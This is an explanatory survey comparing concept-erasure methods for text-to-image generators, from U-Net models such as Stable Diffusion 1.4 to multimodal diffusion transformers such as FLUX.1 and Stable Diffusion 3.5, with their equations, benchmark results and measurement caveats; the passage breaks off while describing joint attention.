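# Concept erasure in text-to-image models: multimodal diffusion transformers compared with U-Nets

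## Image generators, text encoders and the aim of concept erasure

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the way someone runs it, so that it stops producing one target concept but keeps its other abilities. The target concept may be nudity, a real person's face, a painter's style or an ordinary object. Most published methods date from the time of Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of openly released generators from 2022 built around a convolutional network called the U-Net. Newer open generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are built around a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) instead, and some researchers who work on them report that the older methods perform badly there. Whether that is true in general, and which part of the newer design would be responsible, depends on how these models turn text into an image.

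### From a prompt to a picture

A prompt such as "a harbour at night in the style of Van Gogh" goes first to a text encoder, a separate network whose weights stay fixed. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Stable Diffusion 1.x has a single encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, according to the model card from CompVis, the research group that published the model. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 adds a second, larger CLIP encoder and T5-XXL, the encoder half of a Google language model trained only on text.

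Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation needed to generate images by working in the latent space of an autoencoder. An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and a decoder that turns such a grid back into an image. In the Stable Diffusion models, the grid is eight times smaller than the image on each side, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

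Generation begins with a grid of random noise. At each step, the denoising network takes in the current grid, the time and the text vectors, and estimates how the grid should change. A sampler applies part of that change and calls the network again, perhaps 50 times in all, and then the decoder produces the finished image. The words "Van Gogh" therefore affect both the early steps, which determine the layout, and the late ones, which determine the brushwork.

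An erasure method can change the text vectors, the denoising network's weights, the network's activations during a run, or the rule the sampler uses to combine the network's predictions.

### Noise, velocity and guidance

To train the denoising network, developers damage images by a known amount and have the network estimate the damage. Let $x_1$ be the latent grid of a training image, $x_0$ a grid of random noise of the same shape, and $t$ a time that runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all image). The training procedure mixes the two,

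$$x_t = a_t\,x_1 + b_t\,x_0,$$

and gives the network the mixture, the time and the caption $c$. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the network predicts the noise that went in. Its loss is the squared error $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - x_0 \rVert^2$, and the two coefficients follow a curve on which $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$.

Rectified flow, the scheme behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, puts a straight line in place of the curve. In the convention of Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, a paper on erasure in MM-DiTs, the mixture is

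$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0.$$

The derivative with respect to $t$ is $x_1 - x_0$, which has the same value all along the line. The network predicts this velocity, with the loss $\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$, and the sampler moves from noise to image in steps of

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \; v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on Stable Diffusion 3, uses the opposite time direction, with the image at $t = 0$, so only the signs change.

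The line is straight only for one image paired with one sample of noise. Many such lines cross at any point, and the trained network returns an average of their velocities, so the path a sampler follows can still bend. A perfectly straight path would lose nothing from being sampled in fewer steps. When Esser and colleagues used 5 steps instead of 50, the CLIP score (a measure of fit between picture and prompt) fell by 4.30% for their model with 15 transformer blocks and by 2.71% for their model with 38.

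Straight paths alone did not make rectified flow better than the older scheme either. The same team trained 61 variants of the two schemes and their relatives and ranked them over 24 settings. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, behind noise prediction with the older schedule at 2.88. Rectified flow ranked first, with an average of 1.54, only when the team drew more of the training examples from the middle of the time range, where the prediction is hardest.

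Noise and velocity predictions are interchangeable. On the straight line, $x_0 = x_t - t\,v$, so we can compute the noise from the velocity, and vice versa. An erasure loss for noise predictions therefore has a direct counterpart for velocities, up to how heavily each time step is weighted. The change of training objective alone is thus unlikely to make erasure harder.

Both designs lean on a further device, classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect. At every step the sampler obtains one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

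$$\hat{v} = v_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\,\big].$$

When $w = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At $w = 5$, the strongest setting Esser and colleagues tested, the prompt's contribution is multiplied by five. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the same formula with noise in place of velocity. The network has to learn to predict without a prompt, so CompVis dropped the caption in 10% of cases when it trained the later version 1 checkpoints. Esser and colleagues blanked each of their three encoders independently with a probability of 46.4%, so all three were blank in about 10% of cases ($0.464^3 \approx 0.1$).

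The simplest erasure method is negative prompting. The user replaces the empty prompt with a description of the unwanted concept, and the sampler moves away from it. Negative prompting is more complicated with FLUX.1 dev, because Black Forest Labs trained the model with guidance distillation, so that one pass of the network directly yields the guided prediction. Ordinary use of the model therefore involves no empty prompt, and a negative prompt needs a second pass that the developers did not plan for.

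### The two designs side by side

*ConceptAttention* (2025), a study of the internal features of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, explains that both are MM-DiTs trained as rectified flow models. The parameter counts below for the newer models are their makers' figures, taken from the FLUX.1 dev model card and Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1 dev |
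|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | U-Net | MM-DiT with 24 blocks | MM-DiT |
| Size | 860 million parameters | 2.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Route by which text enters | Cross-attention layers | Joint attention, plus one summary vector of the prompt that adjusts every block | Joint attention, plus one summary vector |
| Text encoders | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP bigG/14, T5-XXL | T5-XXL, with CLIP for the summary vector |
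| Tokens | 77 text tokens | 4,096 image tokens; 154 or 333 text tokens | Up to 512 T5 tokens |
| Training objective | Noise prediction | Velocity prediction (rectified flow) | Velocity prediction (rectified flow), with guidance distillation |

In cross-attention, the image features take information from a fixed set of text vectors. In joint attention, text and image tokens pass through one attention operation together, and each can alter the other.

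Stable Diffusion 3.5 turns an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels into a latent grid of 128 by 128, then groups the grid into patches of 2 by 2, which gives 64 by 64, or 4,096, image tokens. The two CLIP encoders share 77 text positions because the model joins their vectors into one longer vector at each position, and T5 adds either 77 or 256 more positions. The Medium model also has additional self-attention in roughly the first half of its blocks. Stability AI's model card, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium*, lists 12 such blocks in one place and 13 in another.

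The models in the first two columns of the table differ in nearly every row, which makes a direct comparison hard to interpret. If a method removes a style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fails on FLUX.1 dev, the cause could be joint attention, T5 or a network fourteen times the size. The training data differ too. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues replaced half of the original captions with fuller ones from a vision-language model (a model that describes images in words). This raised the overall score on GenEval, a test of how well pictures match their prompts, from 43.27 to 49.78. A generator trained on richer descriptions may well connect a concept with more wordings, whatever its architecture.

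An erasure experiment could vary some of these factors separately, because a transformer doesn't have to use joint attention. Esser and colleagues also trained one that takes in text through cross-attention, as a U-Net does, though it fell short of the MM-DiT on image quality and fit to the prompt.

### Why remove a concept from the model itself

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check both the prompts and the generated images. It can't do this for copies that people run themselves, which is possible when the weights are public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev. A downloaded model may come with a safety checker, a classifier that blocks certain images, but the checker is separate software that the user can delete. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the checkers in Diffusers, a widely used library for running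 such models, and adds that a checker leaves the source of the problem in place.

Developers can also filter the training data before they train the model. Esser and colleagues ran detectors over their images and removed explicit ones before training at scale. Fan and colleagues call the approach costly and say that it noticeably hurt the performance of Stable Diffusion 2. Stability AI also warns in its card for the Medium model that filtering does not guarantee the removal of all harmful content. If a painter objects to imitations a year after release, the developer would have to filter the data again and retrain the model, whereas concept erasure starts from the finished model.

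Some erasure methods can be undone once a model's weights are published. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that alter the model from those that attach a component to the network or add logic during sampling. Anyone with the model files can remove these additions and restore the original behaviour. Their method instead replaces a layer through which all the text conditioning has to pass, so deleting the replacement would break the model. This is useful to a developer who has yet to release a model. It is less useful for FLUX.1 dev, because the unedited weights are already in circulation and an edit protects only the copies distributed with it. A hosted service can use a removable method with little risk, because its users have no access to the files.

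The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Separately, Black Forest Labs' licence terms forbid users from creating non-consensual nudity with FLUX.1 dev.

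### How researchers measure erasure

An erasure method has to suppress the target concept and leave everything else alone (preservation), and the standard measures divide along that line.

Researchers usually measure nudity with NudeNet, an open-source detector that marks exposed body parts in an image. They generate images from the same prompts before and after erasure and compare the detections. The prompts often come from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set that Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023; many of its prompts contain no explicit word. Kumar and colleagues report I2P results as counts, with a total of 605 for unedited FLUX.1 dev. Li and colleagues report NudeNet results as a number between 0 and 1, with 0.359 for unedited FLUX.1. Such figures are comparable within a paper but rarely between papers. Li and colleagues report 0.739 for unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium,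 about twice the value for FLUX.1, even though Stability AI trained it on filtered data.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A recognition network turns every image into a feature vector; each set then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the distance is

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

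A lower FID means that the two sets of images are more alike, so the score depends on which set the edited model's images are compared with. Kumar and colleagues, in their main comparison, use images from the same model before the edit, so an FID of zero would mean that the edit had no side effects. Li and colleagues use COCO-30K, a set of everyday scenes with captions. The unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already has an FID of 17.85 on that set, so the relevant measure is the rise above that value.

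The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for a prompt and its vector for the resulting picture. Erasure should leave the score unchanged on unrelated prompts and lower it on prompts that name the target concept, because the picture no longer matches the words. Kumar and colleagues therefore exclude prompts that name the target concept from the calculation.

Researchers use a classifier to measure how well a style or object has been erased. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images prompted with the target concept that the classifier does not recognise as that concept. Retain accuracy is the share of other images that it still recognises correctly. After a style is removed, in-domain retain accuracy is measured on other styles and cross-domain retain accuracy on objects. All of these measures depend on the classifier's accuracy. UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark from which Kumar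 and colleagues took their tasks, comes with a style classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It identified the style correctly in only 3.96% of images from unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 2.12% of those from unedited FLUX.1 dev, so both models would have an unlearning accuracy above 96% before any concept was erased.

Kumar and colleagues therefore switched to LLaVA, a general vision-language model. It found the style in 84 of the 89 test images in which two human raters both saw it. This test measures how often LLaVA misses a style but gives little information about false alarms. LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 62.1% of unedited images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 31.8% of those from FLUX.1 dev. With no erasure at all, style unlearning accuracy would therefore be about 38% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 68% on FLUX.1 dev, so a method that scores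 67% on FLUX.1 dev may have removed nothing. Object recognition does not have this problem, as LLaVA was correct 94.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 95.3% on FLUX.1 dev.

### The claim about transformers

Li and colleagues give the most specific account of why the newer models resist erasure, in a paper due at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026. Their account has three parts.

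Li and colleagues argue that large-scale pre-training embeds a concept deep in the network's representations, where changes to the prompt barely affect it. If so, a method that changes the weights or activations should succeed where a negative prompt fails. They also hold that an MM-DiT has a broader semantic space, so the model can arrive at the same content through variations and associations that a negative prompt's explicit keywords don't cover. Longer or better lists of keywords should then help a little but never enough. Some methods also assume that a concept has its own direction among the vectors of individual tokens, which a simple linear operation can remove. Li and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for the text encoder T5-XXL, because a token's vector there depends on the rest of the sentence.

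This claim concerns tuning-free methods, which leave the weights unchanged, and mostly those that work through the prompt. Li and colleagues make different criticisms of methods that change the weights, saying that many fit only one architecture, that they need a lot of computation, and that they can damage the model's general ability. Their main comparison covers Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 and includes no U-Net, so it can rank methods on an MM-DiT but cannot by itself show that erasing concepts is harder in an MM-DiT than in a U-Net. Fan and colleagues make the broader claim that erasure methods from the U-Net period often fail to transfer to MM-DiTs, whether or not they change the weights. They illustrate this with three weight-changing methods applied to FLUX.1 dev.

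## How concepts are removed from U-Net models

Five methods from 2023 and early 2024 are still standard baselines for concept erasure: ESD, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not, UCE and MACE. The original experiments mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has the same U-Net and text encoder as version 1.5. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) compares against ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE, but with its own settings. For ESD, it uses 200 training updates per erasure request instead of the original 1,000, and ten times the original learning rate.

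### Cross-attention, where the prompt enters

In the U-Net, the prompt affects the image only through the cross-attention layers. Let $e_j$ be the vector that the text encoder returns for token $j$. Each cross-attention layer has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn this vector into a key $k_j = W_k e_j$ and a value $v_j = W_v e_j$. The layer also computes a query $q_i$ from the image features at each position $i$. It compares the query with all the keys and mixes the values accordingly:

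$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. For a single token, the weights $A_{ij}$ form an attention map over the image. The map for "cat" tends to be high where the cat is. Roughly speaking, the keys decide where a word acts and the values decide what it contributes there.

An editor can remove a concept by changing the two matrices, pushing a word's attention map towards zero, or training the network with a loss on only its final prediction.

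### ESD: training the prediction away from the target

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains on the final prediction. It needs a short phrase for the target concept and no images. Write $\theta^*$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $c$ for the target phrase. The edited model should generate an image $x$ with probability

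$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}},$$

so an image becomes less likely the more it looks like an example of $c$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this into a rule about noise predictions, because a diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, such a gradient. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

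The difference in square brackets is the concept's direction, which classifier-free guidance amplifies. ESD's training target is the guidance formula with $w = -\eta$.

In each training step, the model being edited partly denoises an image from the target phrase, which gives $x_t$. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise twice, once with the phrase and once without. The procedure combines these two predictions as above and adjusts $\theta$ to move the edited model's prediction for the phrase towards the result. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps.

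The sampler applies guidance on top of this when someone uses the edited model. Suppose that training succeeded exactly with $\eta = 1$ and left the prediction for the empty prompt unchanged. At a guidance strength of 7.5, prompting with just the target phrase then pushes the sampler away from the concept by 7.5 times the concept's direction. The loss does not specify what the model should draw instead, which may explain a complaint in *All but One* (2023) that ESD tends to map the erased concept to something completely unrelated.

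ESD-x trains only the U-Net's cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all its other weights. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some features of other painters' styles. ESD-x removed his style mainly when the prompt named him. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore recommends ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which the model often produces from prompts that don't mention it.

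Given all 4,703 I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images in which the NudeNet detector found exposed body parts. After ESD-u was used to erase nudity with $\eta = 1$, the model produced 134 such images, a reduction of 83%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but it also cut a classifier's accuracy in recognising ordinary objects in the model's images by 34%, compared with 7% at $\eta = 1$.

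In a test of artistic style removal, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from a given artist. Real works scored 3.85 on average, and images from the unedited model scored 3.21. The score fell to 1.12 with ESD-x, 2.22 with negative prompting and 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion, which also works during sampling, as negative prompting does.

Whole object classes were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes one at a time, and an image classifier still recognised the erased class in 12.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%. For churches the figure was 54.2%, because the edit had removed the crosses but left the buildings. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

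One small experiment suggests that the edit also partly affects prompts that describe the same concept in different words. The team erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "a famous landmark of Paris", each in a separate model, and then asked for the tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images before the edit and in an average of 38 after it.

### Concept Ablation: sending the target to an anchor

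In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), the user names an anchor concept for the model to draw instead of the removed one. The anchor is usually a broader category, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat or "painting" for Van Gogh.

To remove Grumpy Cat, the team had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 images from them with the original model. They then put "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat" in each prompt. Let $a$ be the original anchor prompt and $c$ the altered one. At each step they add noise to an anchor image and minimise

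$$\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,a)\big] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) \big\rVert ,$$

averaged over noise levels with suitable weights. The mark $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the anchor prediction as fixed and moves only the target prediction. A further term, the ordinary training loss on the anchor images, protects cats in general, since the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat".

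Kumari and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. Training directly on mismatched pairs, such as a Grumpy Cat prompt with a picture of a random cat, was slower and worked no better. Maximising the training loss on images of the target damaged related concepts and made the outputs increasingly noisy.

The default method trained the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Training only the text embeddings removed the target concept about as well, but small spelling mistakes in the prompt could bring it back.

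The clearest results are for memorised images, which are pictures from the training data that the model copies almost exactly. For eight prompts known to cause this, the method cut the share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%, here by training all the U-Net's weights. The paper acknowledges that a distant prompt may still produce the target. After the team erased Van Gogh's style, the title of a famous painting still produced the painting. They could erase the title as well, but someone has to find each such case.

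### Forget-Me-Not: suppressing attention to the target

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, went to work on the attention maps themselves. Their method takes a few pictures of the target, real or generated, adds noise to one of them and runs the U-Net on it with a prompt that names the target. It then collects the attention maps for the target's tokens from all the cross-attention layers and minimises the sum of their squares,

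$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{layers}} \big\lVert A_{\cdot,\,n} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

with $n$ marking the target's position in the prompt. If no part of the image attends to the words "Elon Musk", their values cannot contribute to the picture. The method has no anchor and doesn't use the usual noise loss at all. As few as 35 updates can suffice, which took about 30 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues measured the result with a memorisation score. They searched for the text embedding that best reproduces a set of pictures of the target, then computed its similarity to the embedding of the target's name. For Van Gogh the similarity fell from 0.916 to 0.684, but for Elon Musk only from 0.943 to 0.848. The score measures how weakly the name is now linked to the pictures, but not how many images still show the target. An independent test of that gave less favourable results.

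### UCE: solving for new matrices

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that involves no training. UCE treats each key or value matrix as a lookup table from text vectors to outputs and computes a new matrix that changes some entries and keeps others.

Let $E$ be the set of embeddings to edit and $P$ the set to preserve. For each $c$ in $E$ the editor chooses an anchor embedding $c^*$, such as that of "art" for an artist's name or that of the empty prompt for nudity, and sets the desired output to $v^* = W^{\text{old}} c^*$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

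$$\sum_{c \in E} \lVert Wc - v^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \lVert Wp - W^{\text{old}} p \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives a linear equation, whose solution is

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c \in E} v^* c^{T} + \sum_{p \in P} W^{\text{old}} p\,p^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c \in E} c\,c^{T} + \sum_{p \in P} p\,p^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The editor repeats this for $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers, which takes less than a minute in all and requires no images.

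A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that text vectors have two entries instead of CLIP's 768, and that $W^{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix. "Van Gogh" has the embedding $(1, 0)$, and the editor wants it to give the output of "art", $(0, 1)$. "Monet" has the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$ and should stay as it is. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

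Both conditions hold. The first column of $W$ is its output for $(1,0)$, which is $(0,1)$. For Monet, the first entry of the output is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ and the second is $0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.8$.

But the embedding of "art", $(0,1)$, now gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, because "art" was not on the preservation list. With 768 dimensions there is far more room to keep concepts separate, but the edit can still change the output for any concept left off the list.

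The inverse in the formula exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, so 768 dimensions require at least 768 independent embeddings. Gandikota and colleagues meet this requirement by also preserving every coordinate direction. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops the method into a sparse edit, includes this preservation as a term in the objective itself. With the added term, the edit no longer meets its targets exactly. If we add both coordinate directions to the example with a weight of 0.1, Van Gogh goes to about $(0.13, 0.87)$ instead of $(0,1)$, and Monet moves to about $(0.53, 0.87)$.

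UCE reduced recognition of the erased class from 78.2% to 2.6% on the same ten object classes used to test ESD. Recognition of the other classes rose slightly, to 79.8%, though the edits did not explicitly preserve any of them. UCE was less effective than ESD-u at removing nudity. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, it reduced the number of images flagged by NudeNet by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The authors expected this because UCE, like ESD-x, edits only cross-attention. However, UCE changed unrelated images less than either version of ESD.

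The method can also erase only a limited number of artists before image quality drops. Erasing 100 artists while preserving 900 others raised the FID only slightly, from 14.49 for the original model to 15.09. Erasing 500 artists raised it to 72.40.

### MACE: one adapter per concept

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* (mass concept erasure) to remove up to 100 concepts at once. It addresses a weakness in methods that edit only the target's own words. CLIP's text encoder lets tokens exchange information, so the vectors of neighbouring words also carry the concept. In one demonstration, the model still drew a puppy after they replaced the vector for "puppy" in the prompt with that of the end-of-text token.

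MACE therefore starts with the words around the concept's name. For the prompt "a photo of an airplane", it solves a least-squares problem like UCE's, in which the target keys and values for "a", "photo" and "of" are those they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead of "airplane". The keys and values of "airplane" itself stay the same.

Training removes the information about the concept that remains in the target's own tokens. For each concept, the team generates eight images and uses a segmentation model to mark where the concept appears. They then train a LoRA, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the key or value matrix, to reduce the attention that the marked region pays to the target's tokens. This resembles Forget-Me-Not, but applies only to the marked region. Training takes 50 updates per concept, mostly on later sampling steps. In the early steps, a portrait's identity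 is not yet settled, so changes made there to erase Bill Clinton would also affect other people called Bill.

The last stage merges the LoRAs. Let $W'$ be a matrix after the first stage and $\Delta W_i$ the LoRA for concept $i$. MACE looks for a single matrix $W$ that satisfies

$$W e \approx (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e$$

for the embeddings $e$ that belong to concept $i$, and $W p \approx W^{\text{old}} p$ for a set of general embeddings $p$. This is another least-squares problem with a direct solution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) accordingly lists MACE among the closed-form methods, although its middle stage is ordinary training.

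How the LoRAs are merged matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, then ran a face classifier on generated images of them and of 100 celebrities they had not erased. With a plain weighted average of LoRAs trained on all steps equally, the classifier recognised 0.08% of the erased faces but only 32.16% of the retained ones. With the full method, it recognised 4.31% of the erased faces and 84.56% of the retained ones, compared with 96.48% and 93.88% for the unedited model.

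### How complete the removal was

The same paper compared all five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the same tests. For objects, the team erased ten everyday classes, one at a time, and used CLIP to classify 200 images per prompt. For nudity, they erased four words ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") and counted the body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts.

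| | Erased object still recognised | Recognised from a synonym | Other objects recognised | NudeNet detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 743 |
| Concept Ablation | 98.3% | 83.4% | 98.6% | 838 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.0% | 82.6% | 96.7% | 424 |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% | 315 |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% | 123 |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% | 182 |
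| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% | 111 |

On these figures, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not hardly removed the objects. Lu and colleagues note that both can remove particular features of a subject without eliminating the subject. That fits Concept Ablation's original purpose. Turning Grumpy Cat into another cat achieves that purpose, but a classifier that only detects cats would count it as a failure. However, the nudity count for Concept Ablation is higher than for the unedited model, and the choice of object can't explain that.

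This comparison comes from the MACE paper itself. MACE also does worst on everyday captions, with the lowest CLIP score of all the methods in the nudity test (29.41, against 31.34 for the unedited model). Of its 111 remaining detections, 39 are feet, so the total is a poor measure of how explicit the images are.

Results for UCE also differ between papers. The UCE paper reports a 49% reduction in nudity, while the counts above amount to 76%. Lu and colleagues erased additional words, which may account for part of the gap, and the two papers may also count differently, one by image and the other by body part. For artists, UCE's result is worse in Lu and colleagues' paper, which reports an FID of 77.72 after erasing 100 artists, compared with 15.09 in the original paper. This is probably because the original experiment used a much longer list of artists to preserve. The UCE paper found that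 even erasing ten artists required preserving about 500 others to avoid side effects.

*CRCE* (2025) argues that ESD focuses on one target concept without considering which others are close to it in meaning. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that ESD always leaves some nudity because its training target is negatively guided, since methods that apply negative guidance during sampling also fail to remove nudity completely. If this conjecture is correct, it applies to any network trained with ESD's loss. According to *All but One*, the effect of an anchor loss spreads to nearby concepts.

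These cases of incomplete removal all occurred in U-Nets, so the problem is not unique to transformers. A method that leaves traces of a concept in FLUX.1 may also have left them in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### What the methods assume

Some of these methods depend on properties of the U-Net that their authors could take for granted:

- Text enters through separate matrices. $W_k$ and $W_v$ in cross-attention act on text vectors and on nothing else.
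- Every layer receives the same text embeddings. The encoder runs once per prompt, and the U-Net never alters its output.
- A word has a stable vector. "Van Gogh" has roughly the same embedding in every prompt.

UCE depends on three conditions. The matrices it edits must process only text. The embeddings, which it computes once, must be usable at every layer and time step. One embedding, normally that of the concept's last token, must also be able to represent the concept in all future prompts. Kumar and colleagues describe UCE as applicable to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Such projections meet the first condition but don't guarantee the other two.

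Like UCE, MACE relies on separate matrices and unchanging embeddings, both in its first stage and in the merging. It depends less on a concept having a stable vector, because it explicitly handles the way a concept spreads to neighbouring words. The puppy experiment shows that the stable-vector assumption was only approximately true even for CLIP. MACE's first stage still relies on a sample of prompts to represent all the contexts in which the target might occur.

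Forget-Me-Not requires cross-attention maps, and Zhang and colleagues state that it applies only to models with cross-attention. It also requires the concept to stay at the same position in the prompt in every layer, which is guaranteed only if the layers do not change the text embeddings. The vector at that position may vary, because training can include several prompts.

Concept Ablation's loss compares two predictions of the whole network and depends on none of the three properties. By default, the method trains the key and value matrices, which does require separate text matrices, but the version that trains all the weights doesn't have this requirement.

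ESD's loss uses only the network's predictions with and without a phrase, so it can be applied to any model that can make both predictions. The division into ESD-x and ESD-u, however, depends on some layers handling the prompt and the rest not. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline for flow-matching models that uses ESD's loss with velocities in place of noise. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of that model's flow-matching scheduler, the component that sets the sampling steps, but the scheduler is an obstacle only for ESD's original code.

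The least-squares methods are harder to transfer to diffusion transformers. *Mosaic* (2026) adapted MACE to a diffusion transformer by applying MACE's merging rule to the linear weights, and the algebra works for any linear layer. But the quality of the solution is limited by the input vectors used to compute it. When a layer's text inputs change with the image and the time step, the text encoder alone cannot supply those vectors.

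## Joint attention: text and image processed together

Unlike a U-Net, an MM-DiT updates the text vectors in every block, based partly on the image being generated. How much this hinders concept erasure depends on which weights the erasure method edits.

### Four kinds of attention in one matrix

An MM-DiT block receives one vector for every text token and one for every image token. Let $T$ be the matrix with one text vector per row and $I$ the matrix with one image vector per row. A dual-stream block has separate weights for the two, so that

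$$Q_T = T\,W_q^{\text{txt}}, \qquad Q_I = I\,W_q^{\text{img}},$$

and likewise for the keys and values. The block stacks the text rows on top of the image rows and computes one attention matrix for all of them:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{pmatrix} Q_T K_T^{\top} & Q_T K_I^{\top}\\ Q_I K_T^{\top} & Q_I K_I^{\top}\end{pmatrix}\right) = \begin{pmatrix} A_{TT} & A_{TI}\\ A_{IT} & A_{II}\end{pmatrix}.$$

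The softmax makes each row of $A$ sum to one. Multiplying by the stacked values gives the new information for each kind of token,

$$O_T = A_{TT}V_T + A_{TI}V_I, \qquad O_I = A_{IT}V_T + A_{II}V_I .$$

The first letter of each subscript marks the tokens that receive information and the second marks the tokens that supply it. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium uses 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, so $A$ has 4,429 rows and 4,429 columns.

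| Part of the matrix | Direction of influence | Share of entries | Counterpart in a U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_{II}$ | Image to image | 85.5% | Self-attention |
| $A_{IT}$ | Text to image | 7.0% | Cross-attention |
| $A_{TI}$ | Image to text | 7.0% | None |
| $A_{TT}$ | Text to text | 0.6% | None in the U-Net; only the text encoder mixes words |

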